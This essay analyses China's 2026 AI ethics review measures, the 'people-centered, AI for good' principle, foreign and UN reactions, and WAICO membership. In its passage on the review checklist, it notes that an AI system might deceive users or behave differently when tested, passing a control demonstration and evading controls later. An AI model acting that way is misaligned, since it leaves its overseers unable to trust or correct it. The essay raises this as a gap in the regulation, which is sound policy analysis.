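Binding duties are easier to find in the trial measures on AI ethics review, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), which ten government departments issued on 20 March 2026. An English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), calls them a "guideline", which understates how binding they are. The measures apply to research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

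The leader of such a project has to apply to the organization's own ethics committee, or to an outside service center if there is no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, the sources of data and the intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members must attend an ordinary review meeting, and they must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Article 15 tells them what to examine:

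- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- **Fairness:** how developers chose the training data, and what they have done to prevent bias and "algorithmic exploitation", such as software that puts excessive pressure on delivery workers.
- **Control and trustworthiness:** whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
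- **Transparency:** whether developers disclose the system's purpose, logic and risks, and make it easier to explain.
- **Traceability:** whether logs record what happens at every stage, and whether the staff are properly qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the project protects personal data sufficiently.

The list turns the general demand for human control into something a committee can check. For example, reviewers can ask to see the stop button and find out who is allowed to press it. But the list has no specific item on whether a system might deceive its users or behave differently when it detects a test, so a model could pass a demonstration of its controls and still evade them later.

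Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts, whom a provincial authority or central government department appoints. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), an official explanation of the measures, lists them as the development of:

1. systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
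2. algorithms, applications and systems with the power to mobilize public opinion and guide social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The category for public opinion depends on what a system could do to society, whether or not it is faulty or anyone intends harm. An accurate and reliable news app could belong to it because it reaches enough people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. According to CSET's introduction, reviewers must confirm that AI does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order", but the measures themselves refer only to "public order". Still, the category gives officials a reason to examine an AI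 system's political influence as a matter of ethics. The category for highly autonomous systems comes closest to covering loss of control, but it applies only to certain high-risk uses, not to powerful general models as such.

The measures set these time limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Decision by the committee or service center | 30 days after it accepts the application, longer in complex cases |
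| Appeal by the applicant | 3 working days after receiving the decision |
| New decision, if the appeal has good grounds | 7 working days |
| Opinion of the outside experts | 30 days after receiving the application |
| Follow-up reviews | generally at least every 12 months, or every 6 months for the three listed kinds |
| Emergency review | generally 72 hours, or 36 hours for the first stage if outside experts must also review the project |

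Reviewers can approve a project, reject it, or require it to be revised and reviewed again (修改后再审). An unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives this last outcome as "approval after modification", but such a project does not yet have approval. Reviewers can also suspend or end a project later if its risks change.

Under Article 26, a project may skip the outside review if the government already requires registration, filing or a permit for that kind of AI and checks its ethics in the process. The article names recommendation algorithms, generative AI and deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes. These are also the systems most likely to influence public opinion. Many of them may therefore be judged by the regulators who handle registration instead of by outside experts. The ministry presents the exception as a way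 to reduce the burden on companies.

Duties are easier to tell from aims by checking whether a named body has to act and what happens if it does not. The verb 应 ("should" or "shall") does not distinguish them, because it appears in both the Initiative and the measures. Under the measures, ethics committees must examine particular points and decide within 30 days, and violations can lead to penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, privacy and science. Projects must also follow broad principles such as "promoting human well-being", but compliance with these can be checked only through the reviewers' questions. Other articles only "encourage" or "support" activities such as ethics training and research.

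By this standard, the principle adds no duty to the measures, which cite neither its two phrases nor the Initiative. The ministry's explanation mentions 科技向善 ("technology for good"), but as a reason for regulating. The measures build on general ethics review rules from September 2023, a month before Xi announced the Initiative. The Initiative's call for ethical review therefore recommended to other countries a system that China had already begun to set up.

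The drafting of the measures is another reason not to read too much into such lists of principles. The draft list included respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability. The final list dropped both and added privacy, but reviewers must still check whether an organization can trace who and what was responsible for a system's behaviour.

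## How do observers outside China read it?

Most foreign commentary is about China's AI diplomacy as a whole, and little of it examines the words "people-centered, AI for good". After Xi's speech of July 2026, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked five specialists for their reactions. All five wrote about the speech or the conference around it, and none discussed either half of the phrase. Journalists paid it little more attention. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, has one sentence on Xi's "people-centered" approach. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, does not mention it.

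Translation may be part of the reason. In an English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi speaks of AI development that "puts people first" and aims at "sound and positive outcomes". These phrases probably translate the two halves of Xi's new wording, but an English reader is unlikely to recognize them as a set phrase.

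Observers outside China read the policy behind the phrase in roughly four ways: as a bid for influence, as vocabulary that leaves room for political control, as a sign of growing concern about the most capable AI, or as wording too general to bind anyone. Some commentators hold several of these views at once.

### A bid for influence

Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, sees WAICO as China's attempt to compete with the United States over AI governance and as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. WAICO could also bring developing countries onto China's "AI stack", the combination of chips, models and software behind an AI service.

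Open-source models are central to this argument. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and adapt, and Schaefer thinks their popularity gives China a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". This dependence would develop over time, as users came to have engineers who know only Chinese tools, hardware suited to those tools, and a need for newer versions, though a ministry could keep using a model it had already downloaded even if relations with China worsened. Schaefer also reports speculation that Chinese firms may stop publishing their best models, which are expensive to train and riskier to release as they improve. Countries that had built services on the earlier open models would then have to pay for new ones or keep using the old ones.

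Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, writes that China is trying to recruit friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest", so it matters little that officials in Washington dismiss its language about equality and diversity. Most countries have no leading AI laboratory, and an offer to protect them from exclusion matters more to them than to Washington. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group similarly told the Associated Press that Xi's speech was a signal that developing countries can rely on China. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

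The offers in Xi's speech fit this reading well. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, gave 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system, and announced AI cooperation with six non-Western groups of states, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

The Chinese reply is that these are public goods. In People's Daily's *Working together to advance AI for the positive, for good* (2026), the commentator He Yin calls WAICO a response to the aspirations of the Global South and lists AI clinics in Saudi Arabia among the benefits that Chinese technology already brings. This is compatible with Schaefer's and Costigan's views, since a weather warning can save lives and also leave the receiving country's government feeling obliged to China. Schaefer also considers the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts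 to found technology organizations. The disagreement is about what China will want in return, which cannot be settled by promises made at a conference.

### A vocabulary that leaves room for political control

The main reason for suspicion about the language is that "controllable", long a standard term in Chinese AI policy, has several meanings. Rebecca Arcesati points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A foreign government and a Chinese regulator could therefore both endorse "controllable AI" and mean different things by it. The government may be thinking of the ability to shut a system down, while the regulator may also be thinking of what a chatbot says about the Communist Party.

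Arcesati describes a range of meanings and does not accuse Xi of using one to hide another. China's ethics review rules of March 2026 are better evidence that the political meaning matters in practice, because they require extra scrutiny of systems that can mobilize public opinion. However, Arcesati takes Wen Ping's essay in *Qiushi* as a sign of a wider idea of human control that is not just a cover for censorship. But the essay sets no limits on the state, so it does little to reassure people who worry about the state itself.

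Costigan has a similar doubt about culture. Xi said that AI should not undermine the diversity of civilizations or the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Taiwan is building its own language model, partly to depend less on Chinese models. The model draws on Taiwanese government data, the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and the traditional Chinese characters that mainland China has largely abandoned. By Xi's standard this looks like an excellent project, yet Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it. The Chinese government could answer that Xi meant other nations and that it does not regard Taiwan as one. But then which cultures the principle protects would depend on a political judgment.

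China generally responds to this kind of criticism by saying that countries may govern AI differently. Costigan mentions a new initiative on AI agents from the Cyberspace Administration of China, with a section on "respecting diverse governance models". This promise is attractive to governments that resent foreign lectures. But in making it, China comes close to conceding the critics' point, since a state that wanted to use AI for political control could claim the same respect for its own model.

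### A sign of concern about frontier risks

Xiaomeng Lu, who directs research on technology and geopolitics at the consultancy Eurasia Group, gives Xi's speech more credit. Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of a speech or in a list with other topics. In July 2026 Xi prominently discussed "inherent and secondary" risks and called for early warning, days after giving safety more attention than usual at a national science conference. Lu calls this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift".

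Lu attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese AI. When Chinese models were well behind American ones, officials thought it enough to regulate applications. They treated the safety of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products, as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, the risks are more immediate. China also has a diplomatic reason to take them seriously. In 2025, more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state asked the UN for binding limits on AI development. Lu argues that a country hoping to lead has to show such people that it shares their concerns, especially in markets where it wants to sell its models.

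Lu's reading is compatible with Schaefer's, because a government can talk about safety to win influence. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. For other countries, the motive may matter less than whether the talk leads to rules, and Lu says China currently requires little of foundation model developers.

Arcesati agrees that Xi's mention of "loss of control" was new but doubts that it covers alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what its makers intended. An AI can be out of control for other reasons, such as theft by criminals. The best hint of a concern with alignment is Xi's word "inherent", which Arcesati treats as only a hint. The concern in the *Qiushi* essay is that people will lose their judgment, whereas much of the Western debate is about superintelligence that could threaten human existence.

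Conversations at the conference were consistent with Arcesati's caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard speakers at smaller sessions ask whether AI agents should have legal liability, and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory to the end of their working lives. An identity number would help investigators find the robot that caused an accident and its manufacturer, but it would not help them determine whether the robot had learned an unintended aim.

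Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. Arcesati wants to see whether Xi's words lead to more technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. Arcesati thinks restrictions on open-source models would be hard to interpret, because the government might impose them out of worry about alignment or simply to keep Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. Funding for alignment research would be a clearer sign of concern about alignment, because it would not prevent leaks.

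### Wording too general to bind anyone

The complaint that the principle is empty is based more on the texts themselves than on what named critics have said. In the DigiChina forum, it appears mainly as doubt about whether the principle will be put into practice. Lu says it remains to be seen whether words will turn into action, and Costigan expects China's "high-minded proposal" to meet severe obstacles in practice, but neither calls the wording meaningless.

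A stronger argument is that rival governments could easily adopt the phrase. TNW, citing Reuters, reported that at a UN meeting on AI governance in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. An American official could call light regulation people-centered because patients benefit from faster medical discoveries, and a Chinese official could say open-source models are people-centered too. If both are right, the phrase doesn't help anyone choose between their policies.

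China's own description of WAICO adds to the impression that countries risk little by signing. Three days after the ceremony, Xinhua said membership would not bring countries "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on developing AI or affect their cooperation with others. That wording leaves open that some constraints might be necessary, but Xinhua did not name any in the report.

There is still a case for general wording, because governments that disagree about democracy, trade and war can often agree only on general aims. They may fill in the details later, as China did to some extent in its 2025 paper on military AI, which tied "people-centered" to human control and human responsibility. The principle also appears in the agreement that created WAICO, which describes it as an organization that "adheres to the people-centered principle", according to *Signing Ceremony of the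 Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the ministry's summary, though, the organization, rather than its members, adheres to the principle. A member state could therefore ask WAICO to run a people-centered training program, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding that another member change its laws on facial recognition.

### The response of the UN

UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the Chinese government its most useful endorsement. According to the foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Wang Yi on 17 July 2026, Guterres said he "fully endorses the important propositions" in Xi's speech, particularly its emphasis on AI for good, inclusiveness and security. Six days later, People's Daily cited the endorsement as evidence of broad international recognition.

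The UN's own account is much less detailed. Its *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* for that day covers the meeting with Wang in one line, without describing what the two men discussed. The accounts of Guterres's meeting with Xi differ in a similar way. In *President Xi Jinping Meets with United Nations Secretary General António Guterres* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guterres praises China as a champion of "developing AI for good", among other things. The United Nations' *CHINA / GUTERRES XI JINPING* (2026) lists AI only as one of the topics discussed.

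Each side chooses what to publish after a private conversation, so Guterres may well have used the words the Chinese accounts attribute to him. But the claim of full endorsement depends on the Chinese ministry, so his public statements are a safer source.

In his speech at the same opening ceremony, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity must be shaped by all humanity*, Guterres (2026) called the Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and WAICO its "natural development". He described China's open-source strategy as an enormous global success. He also summed up the UN's recent dialogue on AI in Geneva with the words "Technology must serve people – not the other way around", which is close to "people-centered" but doesn't quote it.

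But Guterres departed from the Chinese program in several ways. He said that human rights must be protected, using a term that the Chinese text of the Initiative avoids. He demanded that AI systems be proven safe before they reach children, and that large AI companies disclose the full environmental footprint of their systems. His demand for human control was narrower than Xi's because it covered only life-and-death decisions rather than all AI, but it was stricter because it covered *every* such decision. That would rule out the automatic defence system that China's 2025 military paper might permit.

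Guterres emphasized similar points in Geneva earlier that month. The UN titled its press release *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, and he said that an experiment was being run on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". The UN and China agree that AI should serve people and that poor countries need access to it, but Guterres gives more weight to consent and individual rights.

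### WAICO as a test case

WAICO membership should be firmer evidence of support than speeches, because governments have to decide whether to join. China proposed the organization in July 2025, and for almost a year no country publicly announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Vaid, they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The Asian signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and the African signatories included Ethiopia and Cameroon.

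Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia and Tanzania on the same day and Dominica the day before. Xinhua reported that the foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members by 9 November. The eight late signatories bring the original 29 to only 37, so either one more country signed late or the ministry counted China differently.

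The reported list covers several regions but includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union. It also includes none of the countries that Ng and Chan name as partners in Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement on AI supply chains from late 2025: Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. Chen regards WAICO as China's answer to that arrangement.

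Governments that did not sign do not necessarily oppose the principle. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), officials from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference, far more than the 29 countries that signed. Some may have needed approval at home first. Others might like people-centered AI but not want an organization headquartered in Shanghai, or might fear annoying Washington. A country's memberships also reveal little about the language it will accept, as India shows. India is a partner in Pax Silica, but it also belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a mainly Asian security and economic group. That group's leaders called for "a balance between development and security" in AI regulation, in the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation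 Organization*, and the Initiative pairs the same two goals.

Joining WAICO also doesn't prove much enthusiasm for Chinese principles. Xinhua describes its priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN's work. A poor country with few engineers has good reason to want these things whatever it thinks of Chinese principles, and it can still buy American chips. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications body of former Soviet states, includes safe and ethical AI among WAICO's objectives, but safety is not one of the three priorities Xinhua describes. Joining for the training shows little about how a government would treat a dangerous model.

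Accounts also differ on WAICO's relationship to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relays the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Wang Yi says one of WAICO's three purposes is to support the UN's primary role in AI. Both descriptions can be accurate, since WAICO is legally independent but Guterres attended the signing. Guterres is also building a UN-supported network of training centers for developing countries and plans to recommend a global AI fund. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated institutions for the network. WAICO would fit Wang's description if it sent its money and experts through these programs, while a separate program for the same countries, run from Shanghai, would fit Caixin's.

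WAICO has little activity to judge so far. When China's legislature decided on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement, making China the first country to do so, the foreign ministry was still speaking of preparations to get the organization running. Signing a treaty of this kind normally signals an intention to join, while ratifying it makes the commitment legally binding. Schaefer wanted to see "a broader range of countries" before believing that WAICO was gaining ground. Nine more members in four months is some progress, and Vietnam is a significant addition, but most of the known newcomers come from regions where China's offer was already strongest.
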